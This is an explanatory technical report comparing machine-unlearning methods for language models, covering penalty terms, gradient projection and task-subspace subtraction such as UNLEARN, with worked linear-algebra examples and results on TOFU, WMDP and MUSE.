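# Isolating task subspaces for machine unlearning, compared with penalty terms and gradient manipulation

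## What are unlearning, collateral damage and a task subspace?

Machine unlearning means removing chosen data, knowledge or abilities from a machine-learning model after training, with as little harm as possible to its other abilities. Interest in it grew out of privacy laws such as Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people demand the erasure of their personal data. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning for large language models, counts such laws among the field's main drivers. A company can't delete a document from a language model the way it deletes a row from a database, because training spreads the influence of each document over billions of weights, the adjustable numbers that determine the model's output.

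Besides personal data, developers may also want to remove hazardous knowledge, such as virology that would help someone make a weapon, or a whole ability or habit, such as reading text in photographs or producing toxic comments. These targets differ a lot in size and in how much else depends on them. An obscure person's biography is a few isolated facts, whereas many other skills depend on arithmetic, so one technique is unlikely to remove both equally cleanly.

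The ideal remedy is to discard the model and train a new one without the unwanted data. Ren and colleagues define unlearning by this standard: an unlearned model should produce outputs with the same probabilities as a model retrained without that data. Retraining a large model takes too much computing, however. *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Lizzo and Heck, 2024) gives the example of Llama 2 70B, a 2023 Meta model whose training took about 1.7 million hours of computing on Nvidia A100 chips, or almost two centuries on a single chip. An older workaround, described in *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026), splits the training data into shards and trains a separate sub-model on each. When someone asks for data to be deleted, developers retrain only the sub-models that used it. They have to set this up before training starts, so it can't help with a model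 that has already been trained without it.

Practical methods therefore start from the trained model and two sets of examples. The forget set represents what the model should no longer know or do, and the retain set represents what it should keep. How well the sets represent this depends on where the model learned it. *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between knowledge gained in fine-tuning (a later, smaller round of training) and knowledge gained in pretraining on a huge amount of text. A researcher can split fine-tuning data exactly into the two sets, but for pretraining knowledge both sets are only samples.

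Collateral damage is loss of ability on anything other than the target, whether or not the retain set covers it. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, removed biosecurity and cybersecurity knowledge from the open chat model Zephyr-7B, using Wikipedia text as the retain set. The model kept its college-level biology and computer science but lost much of its introductory virology and computer security. The researchers had wanted to keep those too, but the retain set did little to protect them.

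### Directions, projection and rank

The subspace approach uses some linear algebra. Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers (a vector) and multiplies it by a weight matrix to produce another vector. In a language model, the input vector, or activation, encodes the text at that point in the computation. Two vectors have the same direction if one is a positive multiple of the other, as with (1, 2) and (3, 6). The span of a set of vectors is everything that can be made by scaling and adding them. A span is also called a subspace, and lines and planes through the origin are examples. Two vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles, if multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products gives zero, as with (1, 2) and (2, −1).

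The matrix M with rows (2, 4) and (1, 2) turns the input (1, 2) into (10, 5) and the input (2, −1) into (0, 0). Every output is a multiple of (2, 1), so M has rank one. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its outputs. Singular value decomposition breaks any matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a singular value, which is the factor by which the piece stretches an input along its input direction. M has a single piece, with input direction (1, 2), output direction (2, 1) and singular value 5. A large matrix has thousands of pieces, but if a few singular values are much larger than the rest, their directions account for nearly everything the matrix does.

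Now suppose that M is the part of a layer's weights that comes from training on an unwanted task. Subtracting M leaves the layer's output for (2, −1) unchanged, but it changes the output for (1, 0), because M turns (1, 0) into (2, 1). If an ability worth keeping depends on inputs along (1, 0), that change is collateral damage.

Projection can avoid this. Projecting (1, 2) onto (1, 0) gives (1, 0) and leaves a remainder, (0, 2), that is orthogonal to (1, 0). Rebuilding M with the remainder as its input direction gives a matrix with rows (0, 4) and (0, 2). Subtracting this matrix leaves the output for (1, 0) unchanged, but it also removes less of the task. For the unwanted input (1, 2), the rebuilt matrix gives (8, 4) where M gave (10, 5), so a fifth of the task's contribution survives. It survives because sparing (1, 0) requires keeping the part of the task's input direction that lies along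 (1, 0).

The same arithmetic works for subspaces with many directions. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), which presents a method of this kind called LOCUS, measures overlap as the average squared cosine of the angles between two subspaces. The overlap is 0 if the subspaces are orthogonal and 1 if the unwanted capability's directions lie entirely inside those needed for general use. In the small example it is 0.2, which matches the earlier result of one fifth.

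A task matrix is the matrix of weights or weight changes that training on a task produces in one layer. A task subspace is the span of the few main directions of a task matrix, or of a layer's activations on that task.

### Why a task might occupy few directions

Nothing guarantees that a task has a few main directions. Much of the encouragement came from two techniques that researchers developed for other purposes.

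*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task vector, which is a model's weights after fine-tuning on a task minus its weights before. Adding the vector to the original model gives the fine-tuned one. Subtracting it, at a strength tuned on held-out data, made the model worse at the task. The researchers tested this on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using eight image-recognition tasks. In the largest version, average accuracy on the target tasks fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, the general test used as a control, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector of the same size lowered ImageNet accuracy just as much but barely changed accuracy on the target tasks. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to do badly on the forget set, lowered accuracy to 3.9% on the target tasks and 16.3% on ImageNet.

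Ilharco and colleagues also found that vectors for different tasks are usually close to orthogonal. This is weak evidence that tasks occupy separate subspaces, since two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are nearly always close to orthogonal. The exceptions are more informative. Vectors for digit-recognition tasks resembled each other, as did those for two sets of satellite images, which suggests that the geometry reflects what the tasks have in common. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of ways to combine models, still lists approximate orthogonality as an assumption behind adding task vectors.

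A task vector covers every weight in the model but doesn't show what rank of change a task needs. The usual evidence about rank comes from low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) froze a layer's original matrix W₀ and trained only a correction made of two thin matrices, B and A, so that an input x produces the output h = W₀x + BAx. The small dimension that B and A share limits the rank of the correction. On GPT-3, where full rank can be as high as 12,288, they adapted two of the matrices in each attention layer and tested the result on turning questions into database queries. A rank-one correction scored 73.4%, compared with 73.5% for rank 64. When they compared corrections trained at ranks 8 and 64, only the leading directions overlapped substantially, and they suspected that the others were mostly noise.

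More recently, *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) trained far fewer parameters. It raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by training only 13. That result needed reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and is rewarded for correct ones. Supervised training on written solutions reached only 83% with 13 parameters, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match. The number of directions therefore depends on the training method as well as the task, and the task matrices in Lizzo and Heck's UNLEARN come from supervised training.

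A larger gap in the argument is that LoRA shows a small *change* can be enough to make a model good at a task, but not that what the model already knew about the task sits in equally few directions. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures* (2025) notes that the correction is low-rank but the resulting matrix may still have full rank. Hu and colleagues found that their rank-four correction mainly amplified, by a factor of about 21, directions already present but not prominent in GPT-3's weights. If fine-tuning largely strengthens features that pretraining already built, subtracting the correction may weaken those features without erasing them. Hu and colleagues also doubted that a small rank would work for every task, and gave the example of a task in a language the model had not trained on.

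### How researchers score forgetting and damage

TOFU (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is one of three benchmarks that recur in the experiments. It consists of 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on the full set, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors never existed, a second model fine-tuned only on the retained authors shows exactly what perfect forgetting looks like. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models.

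Its forgetting score compares the unlearned model with that second model. Each question in the forget set gets a truth ratio, which is the average probability the model gives to several wrong answers divided by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the right one. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then checks whether the two models' ratios come from the same distribution, and its p-value is the forget quality. A tiny value means the models are easy to tell apart, so forgetting has failed. Llama 3 scores about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ before any unlearning. Maini and colleagues set the threshold at 0.05. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) requires more than 0.1, which is the threshold for the subspace results on TOFU. Passing means only that the test found no clear difference, and the test is less likely to detect one with the 40 questions of the smallest forget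 set than with the 400 of the largest.

Collateral damage on TOFU lowers model utility, the harmonic mean of nine scores. These come from applying three measures of answer quality to each of three sets of questions, which cover the retained invented authors, real authors and general facts. A harmonic mean falls sharply when any one score is near zero. For example, eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.80 but a harmonic mean of 0.08. The three sets are increasingly distant from the forget set, and in one run that Maini and colleagues analysed in detail, the damage decreased with distance, from worst on the retained invented authors to slight on general facts.

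TOFU is a limited test because the model learns about the invented authors in one short round of fine-tuning, where a low-rank change is most plausible. Lizzo and Heck caution that real information from pretraining may be represented differently.

WMDP, the benchmark from Li and colleagues' work on Zephyr-7B, tests that kind of knowledge with four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, chosen as stand-ins for more dangerous material. A lower score means more forgetting, down to the 25% expected from guessing. Since a broken model also scores 25%, researchers report WMDP alongside MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic and professional subjects, where the score should stay the same. In the Zephyr-7B experiment, biosecurity accuracy fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, while MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The same model lost its virology knowledge, so a steady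 MMLU average can hide severe damage in subjects close to the target.

### The claim

Researchers try to limit collateral damage in three main ways. Penalty methods add a weighted term to the training loss to discourage harm to retained abilities. Gradient manipulation changes the direction of each training update, usually by projection, so that it conflicts less with retention. Subspace methods find the unwanted task's directions, set aside what these share with related tasks, and remove the rest from the weights. These categories can overlap. For example, *Unmerge* (2026) subtracts from the weights, but chooses what to subtract using an objective that penalizes leakage into retained activations.

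This report examines Lizzo and Heck's claim, made with UNLEARN, that isolating a task's subspace before changing the model produces at least as much forgetting as penalty terms or gradient manipulation, with less collateral damage, especially to closely related abilities. The claim depends on the unwanted task having directions that are mostly its own.

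## How do penalty terms and gradient manipulation protect other abilities?

Both approaches usually start from gradient ascent on the forget set. Training normally adjusts a model's weights to lower the loss −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word). Gradient ascent instead adjusts them to raise the loss on the forget set. It requires little more than a sign change in the training code, but it can ruin a model within a few steps.

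### Why gradient ascent ruins models

A language model computes a score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. If the target token has probability p, the loss is −log p, and its gradient with respect to that token's score has size 1 − p. In normal training, the gradient is large while the model is wrong and small once it is right. Gradient ascent reverses the gradient's direction but keeps its size. When the unwanted target token has a probability of 0.9, the size is 0.1, and when the probability has dropped to 0.01, the size is 0.99. Gradient ascent therefore pushes hardest on what the model has already forgotten. Because −log p has no upper limit, gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point, and it keeps changing weights that other abilities need.

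Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. For logistic regression, a much simpler model, they proved that gradient ascent moves the weights away from their original values at a constant speed. In their TOFU experiment with the smallest forget set, forget quality peaked at the sixth update and then fell drastically. Stopping at the right moment would help, but they found no pattern in when that moment comes.

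The damage can also lower the forgetting score. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) used gradient ascent to remove ten TOFU authors from Llama 2 7B. Model utility fell from 0.62 to zero, and forget quality was about 2 × 10⁻⁹. A model that has never seen the authors gives fluent wrong answers, so one that produces gibberish is easy to distinguish from it.

Subtracting a task vector is in theory more stable than gradient ascent. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) proves that, in logistic regression, the task-vector method converges, while the gradient in gradient ascent stays above a positive constant. But convergence doesn't guarantee forgetting. When Fan and colleagues subtracted a task vector to remove memorised books, the score for verbatim recall fell only from 99.6 to 99.3.

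### Three penalties

Let F be the average loss on the forget set, R the average loss on the retain set and θ the model's weights. Gradient difference minimises

R(θ) − γF(θ)

The first term keeps the model good at the retain set, the second makes it worse at the forget set, and γ sets how much forgetting counts. Dividing by γ gives −F(θ) + λR(θ), with λ = 1/γ, so the retain loss becomes a penalty term with weight λ. Maini and colleagues weighted the two losses equally and drew one retain example for each forget example. *LUME* (2025), a benchmark paper, warns that the outcome depends on the size of the retain set and that the model may generalise poorly to new examples.

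A second penalty compares the model with its original self. It replaces R with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over positions in the retain text:

−F(θ) + λ · average of Σ p₀(v) log(p₀(v)/p(v))

The sum runs over every possible next token v, to which the original model gives probability p₀(v) and the current model gives p(v). The divergence is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions become less similar. The retain loss trains the model to predict the actual text, whereas the KL penalty trains it to match the original model's predictions, including their uncertainty and mistakes.

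The third penalty applies to the weights themselves. It comes from elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017 to stop a model from losing old tasks as it learns new ones. Adapted to unlearning, it gives

−F(θ) + (λ/2) Σ cᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)²

Here θ₀ᵢ is the original value of weight i, and cᵢ measures how much predictions on retained data depend on that weight. It is usually the average squared gradient on that data. Moving an important weight therefore adds a larger penalty than moving an unimportant one by the same amount.

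This penalty contains some information about location, but only for each weight separately. Suppose a retained output depends on the sum of two weights. Raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 doesn't change the output, but raising both by 1 does. The penalty is the same in both cases because it doesn't account for how changes to different weights combine.

Even with a penalty added, −F can still fall without limit and outweigh the penalty. In Zhang and colleagues' smallest TOFU task, gradient ascent with a retain loss peaked and declined much as it did without one.

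### Making the push fade

Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, fixes the forget loss itself. Zhang and colleagues derived it from a method for training models on pairs of better and worse answers, by keeping only the worse ones. It minimises

(2/β) · average of log(1 + (P/P₀)ᵝ)

where P is the probability that the current model gives to a whole answer in the forget set, and P₀ is the probability that the original model gave to it. This loss can't go below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by 2Pᵝ/(Pᵝ + P₀ᵝ). That factor is 1 at the start and shrinks as the model forgets the answer. The number β sets how quickly it shrinks. At β = 0.5, for example, the factor is 0.2 once the answer is 81 times less likely than before. As β approaches zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

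Zhang and colleagues proved that, for logistic regression, a model's distance from its original weights under NPO grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. In practice they combined NPO with a retain loss. With 20 TOFU authors to forget, this combination was the only method they tested that passed the 0.05 threshold for forget quality while largely preserving model utility. Lizzo and Heck, who favour subspace methods, also say that NPO makes optimisation more stable and balances forgetting and utility better.

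Zhang and colleagues found that raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 unexpectedly improved forget quality as well as model utility. They suspect that the retain examples preserve the usual form of an answer, so the model gives fluent wrong answers, as a retrained model would. Forget quality declined again as the weight rose from 2 to 5. Larger forget sets needed different settings, so they used a weight of 5 to forget half of the authors and 12 to forget 90% of them. In both cases, forget quality passed 0.05 and model utility was above 0.55.

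Fan and colleagues found a weakness in the comparison with P₀. NPO tries to make every answer much less likely than it was, including answers that the original model barely knew. It can therefore spend effort on easy cases and leave strongly memorised ones under-forgotten. The fading factor is also close to 1 for every answer during the first pass through the data, when NPO behaves much like gradient ascent. Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the original model and adjusts for length:

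(2/β) · average of log(1 + Qᵝ)

For an answer of n tokens, Q is the nth root of P, so it represents a typical probability per token. The full version also has a margin term, which is normally zero. When the task was to forget ten authors, SimNPO reached a forget quality of 0.99 and a model utility of 0.58, compared with 0.79 and 0.57 for NPO.

Those utility scores are close to the original 0.62, but the model got much worse on material similar to what it was meant to forget. On questions about the retained invented authors, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell from 0.98 to 0.54 with SimNPO and to 0.47 with NPO. The overlap hardly changed on questions about real authors and general facts. The damage occurred even though the penalty, a retain loss, had trained the model directly on the retained invented authors.

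Unlearning also caused substantial damage on MUSE, a benchmark for removing news articles and books. The original model scored 67 on questions about retained books. After unlearning, it scored 48 with SimNPO, 24 with NPO and 0.1 with gradient difference.

A gentler unlearning objective may also remove less. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) reports that gradient ascent removes the targeted data more strongly than NPO does. Li and colleagues' survey of unlearning similarly rates gradient ascent high on robust forgetting and low on preserving utility, and rates preference methods medium on robust forgetting and high on preserving utility.

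### How good is a well-tuned penalty?

Many papers compare a new method with older ones that may not have had the same tuning. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) gave each of eight methods 27 tuning trials on TOFU, using Llama 3.2 1B, and scored the tuned models on memorisation, utility and privacy. The memorisation score measured how much of the forget set was gone. The utility score combined TOFU's model utility with the fluency of answers about the forgotten authors. The privacy score measured whether attacks that try to detect training data gave the same results as on a retrained model.

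| Method | Memorisation | Privacy | Utility | Combined | Combined without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

Higher is better in every column, and the combined scores are harmonic means. SimNPO had the highest overall score of the eight methods, not far below the retrained model's 0.58. Gradient difference had the lowest overall score, but it ranked first when the privacy score was left out.

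The reversal happens because gradient difference forgets more than retraining would. The retrained model scores only 0.31 on memorisation, since it can still guess some answers. An attacker can detect this excess forgetting, which may matter to someone who has asked for their data to be deleted. It probably doesn't matter to a developer removing weapons knowledge, and for that purpose a well-tuned simple penalty is a strong competitor.

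Gradient difference came last partly because of how it was tuned. Dorna and colleagues chose settings by memorisation and utility alone, because computing the privacy scores requires a retrained model that developers wouldn't normally have. This favoured settings that made models forget too much. The comparison shows how well penalties can do, but it included no gradient-projection or subspace methods to rank them against.

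### What a single weight leaves out

Supporters of subspace methods can object that λ sets how much damage to accept but contains no information about where forget and retain knowledge overlap. If the two share only some directions, the ideal update would be restricted only in those, but raising λ strengthens the whole penalty.

This objection is partly unfair. Although λ is a single number, the penalty it multiplies depends on the direction of the weight change, since some changes raise the KL divergence a lot and others barely raise it. But the first update is pure gradient ascent, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the original weights. The penalty starts to correct the model only after the weights have moved. The retain loss has nearly the same problem if training has already brought it close to its minimum.

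*Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) analyses the singular directions of a layer's gradient matrices. Where the forget and retain gradients conflict strongly enough along one of these directions, any update along it that improves one goal makes the other worse, so no value of λ helps.

How much forgetting conflicts with retaining other abilities depends on the model as well as the method. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained small language models that differed in how much structure biology shared with other subjects. They then removed biology using a version of gradient ascent with a retain penalty and a forgetting update that weakens as tokens become unlikely. For the same amount of forgetting, the retain loss rose about four times as much in the most entangled model as in the least entangled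 models.

One remedy is to rebalance the forget and retain gradients at every step. Let f be the gradient of the forget loss and r the gradient of the retain loss. Ren and colleagues describe NGDiff, which steps against r/|r| − f/|f|, where the bars denote length. Dividing by the lengths stops the larger gradient from dominating. If φ is the angle between f and r, the dot product of this direction with r is |r|(1 − cos φ), which is never negative. A small enough step therefore doesn't raise the retain loss, and by the same calculation it doesn't lower the forget loss. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), NGDiff reached 40% higher model utility on TOFU than standard gradient difference, with comparable forgetting. NGDiff also adjusts its learning rate automatically, which may account for some of the gain.

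### Projecting the forget gradient

Gradient projection removes the conflicting part of the update before the model takes a step. It replaces f with

f⊥ = f − ((f · r)/(r · r)) r

This is the projection used earlier on a task matrix, applied here to a training update. The remainder f⊥ is orthogonal to r, so a small step of size η along f⊥ changes the retain loss by about η(r · f⊥), which is zero. To first order, the model can forget without increasing the retain loss, and no λ is needed.

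The idea comes from research on training one model for several tasks. In 2020, Yu and colleagues introduced PCGrad, often called gradient surgery, which projects one task's gradient away from another's when the two conflict. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) describes two other early versions. Orthogonal gradient descent (2020) stores gradients from earlier tasks and keeps new updates orthogonal to them. Gradient projection memory (2021) instead stores the main directions of each layer's input activations, and also keeps new updates orthogonal to them. The 2026 method uses such directions to stop later deletion requests from undoing earlier ones.

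It makes sense to project only when there is a conflict, because raising the forget loss sometimes also lowers the retain loss, and projection would remove that benefit. *MAAT* (2026) projects only if f · r is positive, and adds a KL penalty. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) checks for conflict separately in each module of the network, so that a conflict in one module doesn't restrict updates in the others.

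The main limit of the first-order guarantee is that the retain gradient changes as soon as the model moves, so a direction that was safe at the start becomes harmful further along. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and a retain loss of (a² + b²)/2. At a = 1, b = 0, the retain gradient is (1, 0). If the forget gradient is (1, 1), the projected gradient is (0, 1). A step of size 0.1 along the original forget gradient raises the retain loss by 0.11, while the same step along the projected one raises it by only 0.005. But one projected step of size 1 raises it by 0.5. Ten steps of length 0.1, with a new projection each time, would raise it by 0.05.

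*Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) shows that, in general, projection removes the part of the change in retain loss that is proportional to η, but leaves a part equal to about half of η² times the curvature of the retain loss along f⊥. In the example, the retain loss is lowest at a = b = 0. Its gradient is zero there, so projection has nothing to remove and all the damage comes from curvature. A well-trained model begins unlearning close to such a point, so the guarantee may protect it least at the start.

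The optimiser can also spoil the projection. Optimisers such as AdamW, a common choice for language models, rescale the update to each weight separately. The vector (1, −1) is orthogonal to (1, 1), but doubling its second entry gives (1, −2), which isn't. *Geometric-disentangelment Unlearning* (2025) argues for projections that take the optimiser into account.

Orthogonal gradients don't prove good separation, because they seem to arise during unlearning whether or not a method aims for them. *UNO* (2025) adds a loss term that rewards orthogonality between the forget and retain gradients. In its experiment on replacing one dog breed with another in an image generator, the gradients also became orthogonal under ordinary gradient surgery, which has no such term.

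### OrthoGrad and small retain sets

A forget gradient can be orthogonal to the average retain gradient and still conflict with individual retain examples. Suppose two retain examples have gradients (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), which average to (1, 0, 0). A forget gradient of (0, 1, 1) is orthogonal to that average, but following it raises one example's loss and lowers the other's. Projecting both individual gradients out of the forget gradient leaves (0, 0, 1), and following this changes neither example's loss to first order.

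*Go Beyond Your Means* (Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues, 2025) introduced OrthoGrad for unlearning with small retain sets. At each step, OrthoGrad computes a separate gradient for every example in a batch of retain data, finds an orthonormal basis for their span and removes the forget gradient's component in that span. The paper's justification is based on the weight settings that leave the loss on every retain example unchanged. If the loss is smooth and the examples' gradients are independent, these settings form a smooth surface of d − N dimensions, where d is the number of weights and N is the number of retain examples. Moving along this surface would not harm performance on the retain set. OrthoGrad only approximates this movement because it takes finite steps and uses one batch at a time.

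For a model with a billion weights and 10,000 retain examples, that surface would have 999,990,000 dimensions, and the argument doesn't guarantee that moving along it preserves abilities the examples don't represent. In one experiment, Shamsian and colleagues made a classifier unlearn random images from its training collection, using retain images of the same classes from a different collection. OrthoGrad had the best overall score of the methods they tested, but accuracy on new images from the original collection still fell from 82% to 68%.

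OrthoGrad's clearest success was in speech recognition. The test was to make Whisper-Tiny, a small OpenAI transcription model, unable to transcribe a particular speaker, with results averaged over five speakers. The model's error rate on other people's speech rose from 11% to 14% with OrthoGrad, to 33% with GDR-GMA, which projects against the average retain gradient, and to 86% with a form of gradient difference.

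Projection explains only part of the improvement. Projecting against individual gradients, with no other changes, gave an error rate of 27%, compared with 29% for the average gradient, though the results varied much less between speakers. Training only low-rank LoRA corrections instead of all the weights then cut the error to 16%, and adding the retain gradient to the update brought it to 14%. The largest improvement came from limiting the rank of the change, but LoRA didn't help the version that used the average gradient, so its benefit seems to depend on projecting against individual gradients. Adding the retain gradient also reintroduces a single number that balances forgetting against retention, much like λ.

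On ImageNet, the best method depended on what the model had to forget. When Shamsian and colleagues removed 5,000 random images from the classifier ResNet-18, OrthoGrad reached the forgetting target and lost 2.2 points of test accuracy. GDR-GMA lost 2.8, and SSD missed the target. When they removed whole classes, SSD did better, losing 0.6 points while OrthoGrad lost 2.5. SSD shrinks the weights that matter most to the forget set and doesn't use projection. A class of similar images is more likely than a random collection to have weights of its own, which may explain why SSD worked for classes but not for random images.

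## How is a task's subspace found and subtracted from the weights?

Subspace methods grew out of task arithmetic, a method Ilharco and colleagues introduced for subtracting task vectors from a model's weights. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model's weights. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, where higher means worse prediction, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9.

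A task vector contains everything that fine-tuning changed, including changes that could also help with other tasks. In their survey, Lizzo and Heck describe a 2024 method called Ethos, which breaks a task vector into its main components, separates general knowledge from unwanted knowledge, and subtracts only the unwanted components. Their own method, UNLEARN, trains a low-rank matrix for the unwanted task in each layer. It also trains on a related task, removes the directions that the matrix shares with that task, and subtracts the rest from the model's weights.

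### Training the task matrix

UNLEARN needs examples of the unwanted task, such as the GSM8K mathematics problems, but not the model's original training data. Lizzo and Heck work through the network one layer at a time, keeping the other layers frozen. In each layer they train a matrix T to maximise

Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is a question, yₜ is token number t of its answer, and the sum runs over every token of every answer. When the loss on held-out examples stops falling, they freeze that layer and move on to the next. They chose this procedure because they believe that later layers contain more task-specific information than early ones.

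T has the same shape as its weight matrix. Like a LoRA correction, it is the product of two thin matrices, F and G, whose shared dimension k limits its rank. If the weight matrix is 8,192 by 8,192 and k is 16, F and G together have about 262,000 entries, compared with 67 million in the full matrix. The main experiments used Llama 2 70B with k = 16 and changed only the attention matrices. When Lizzo and Heck tried ranks from 1 to 32 on a reading-comprehension task, ranks above 4 brought little improvement.

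### Setting aside what two tasks share

Subtracting T on its own also damages similar tasks. To limit this, Lizzo and Heck use subspace discrimination. They train a second matrix on a related task worth keeping, then apply singular value decomposition to both. Let uₖ be a singular vector of the unwanted task's matrix, and let w₁, w₂ and so on be the singular vectors of the related task's matrix. For each uₖ they compute

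u′ₖ = uₖ − Σⱼ ((uₖ · wⱼ)/(wⱼ · wⱼ)) wⱼ

This is a Gram–Schmidt step, which repeats the projection used earlier for each wⱼ in turn. Because the vectors wⱼ are orthogonal to each other, removing one component doesn't bring back another, and u′ₖ ends up orthogonal to the related task's whole subspace. Lizzo and Heck then rebuild the matrix with its original singular values σₖ:

T′ = Σₖ σₖ u′ₖ vₖᵀ

Here vₖ is the other singular vector of the same rank-one piece. In the 2024 preprint of UNLEARN, Lizzo and Heck subtract T′ from the layer's weights.

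Suppose that the related task occupies the direction (1, 0) and the unwanted task occupies (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 0.6, so discrimination subtracts (0.6, 0) from the unwanted task's direction and leaves (0, 0.8). The squared length of this remainder is 0.64, so the method removes 64% of the unwanted task's squared size from the model and leaves 36%. In general, it removes a fraction 1 − c², where c is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. This fraction is 91% for a cosine of 0.3 and less than 10% for a cosine of 0.95. A better algorithm wouldn't avoid this, because the part left behind lies along the direction that the method is supposed to spare. These percentages describe the size of the weight change, and the loss of ability may be larger or smaller.

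*CBD* (2026) reports the same difficulty in a different setting, where a small probe model learns to diverge from a reference model on forget inputs. When forget and retain examples were very similar, protecting every retain direction also suppressed part of the useful forgetting signal. The method therefore chooses directions that separate the two sets well with little loss of retention.

Overlap can also be one-sided. Suppose that arithmetic occupies only (1, 0, 0), while word problems occupy both (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) because they require calculation as well as reading. We can still subtract the part along (0, 1, 0) to remove word problems and spare arithmetic, but we can't remove arithmetic alone, because its only direction is shared with word problems. Lizzo and Heck saw roughly this pattern. Using discrimination, they removed GSM8K while keeping most of the model's arithmetic, but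 when they targeted arithmetic, both abilities largely survived. They concluded that the arithmetic subspace lies inside the GSM8K one.

Discrimination should make little difference for unrelated tasks. *Reveal and Release* (2025) trained low-rank corrections to Llama 3 8B on forget data and on retain data, then compared the eight main directions of each. For toxicity, coding and recognising names in text, the average similarity was below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

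When several related tasks need protecting, Lizzo and Heck add their matrices together before applying the formula. This can lose information. Suppose two retained tasks respond to the same input direction v, one with output (1, 0, 0) and the other with (0, 1, 0). The sum of their matrices has only one output direction, (1, 1, 0), so discrimination would leave (1, −1, 0) unprotected even though both tasks use it. Placing the matrices side by side would preserve both directions.

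### Removing part of the overlap

The version of UNLEARN published in 2025 includes a weight α between 0 and 1:

W′ = W − αT′ − (1 − α)T

At α = 0, it subtracts the whole task matrix and ignores the related task. At α = 1, it applies full discrimination, as in the preprint. The formula is easier to interpret when rearranged as

W′ = W − T′ − (1 − α)(T − T′)

T′ is the part that belongs to the unwanted task alone, and UNLEARN always subtracts all of it. T − T′ is the shared part, and α determines how much of it UNLEARN also subtracts. In the earlier example, α = 0.75 subtracts (0.15, 0.8). Lizzo and Heck considered this setting a good balance for GSM8K, since full discrimination protected arithmetic better but left more of the unwanted ability. Much like λ in a penalty method, α trades forgetting against retention, but it only affects directions that the two tasks share.

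*Unmerge* handles overlap more gradually and doesn't train a separate task matrix. It starts with the total weight change from training, restricts this to the main directions of the layer's inputs on the forget set, and reduces the parts that overlap with retained inputs. If there is one forget direction and one retain direction with cosine c between them, the best solution to its objective subtracts a fraction

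1/(1 + γ + λc²)

of the weight change along the forget direction, where λ penalises overlap with retained inputs and γ penalises large changes. With λ = 1 and γ = 0, this is 74% for a cosine of 0.6 and 53% for a cosine of 0.95. UNLEARN rotates the forget direction away from the retained one, whereas Unmerge keeps the direction and subtracts less along it. For closely related tasks, Unmerge can therefore remove much more, but at a cosine of 0.95 about half of the forget component's original size also comes out of the retained direction.

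### Does the task matrix line up with the model?

Subtraction works as intended only if a direction represents the same thing in T as in the model's weights W. Whether it does depends on the weights from which T's training starts, and Lizzo and Heck's papers give conflicting descriptions of those weights.

Both the preprint and the published version of *UNLEARN* describe replacing every layer's pretrained weights with random ones before training. Both also describe modifying a LoRA software package to train FG from scratch instead of as a correction to an existing model. Lizzo and Heck again describe a random start in their October 2026 paper on privacy. But in *QR-Erase*, a faster variant of the method released in August, Lizzo and Heck (2026) write that UNLEARN's task matrices come from LoRA fine-tuning, and cite the 2025 paper for this. The two descriptions are incompatible because LoRA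 trains a correction to the pretrained weights.

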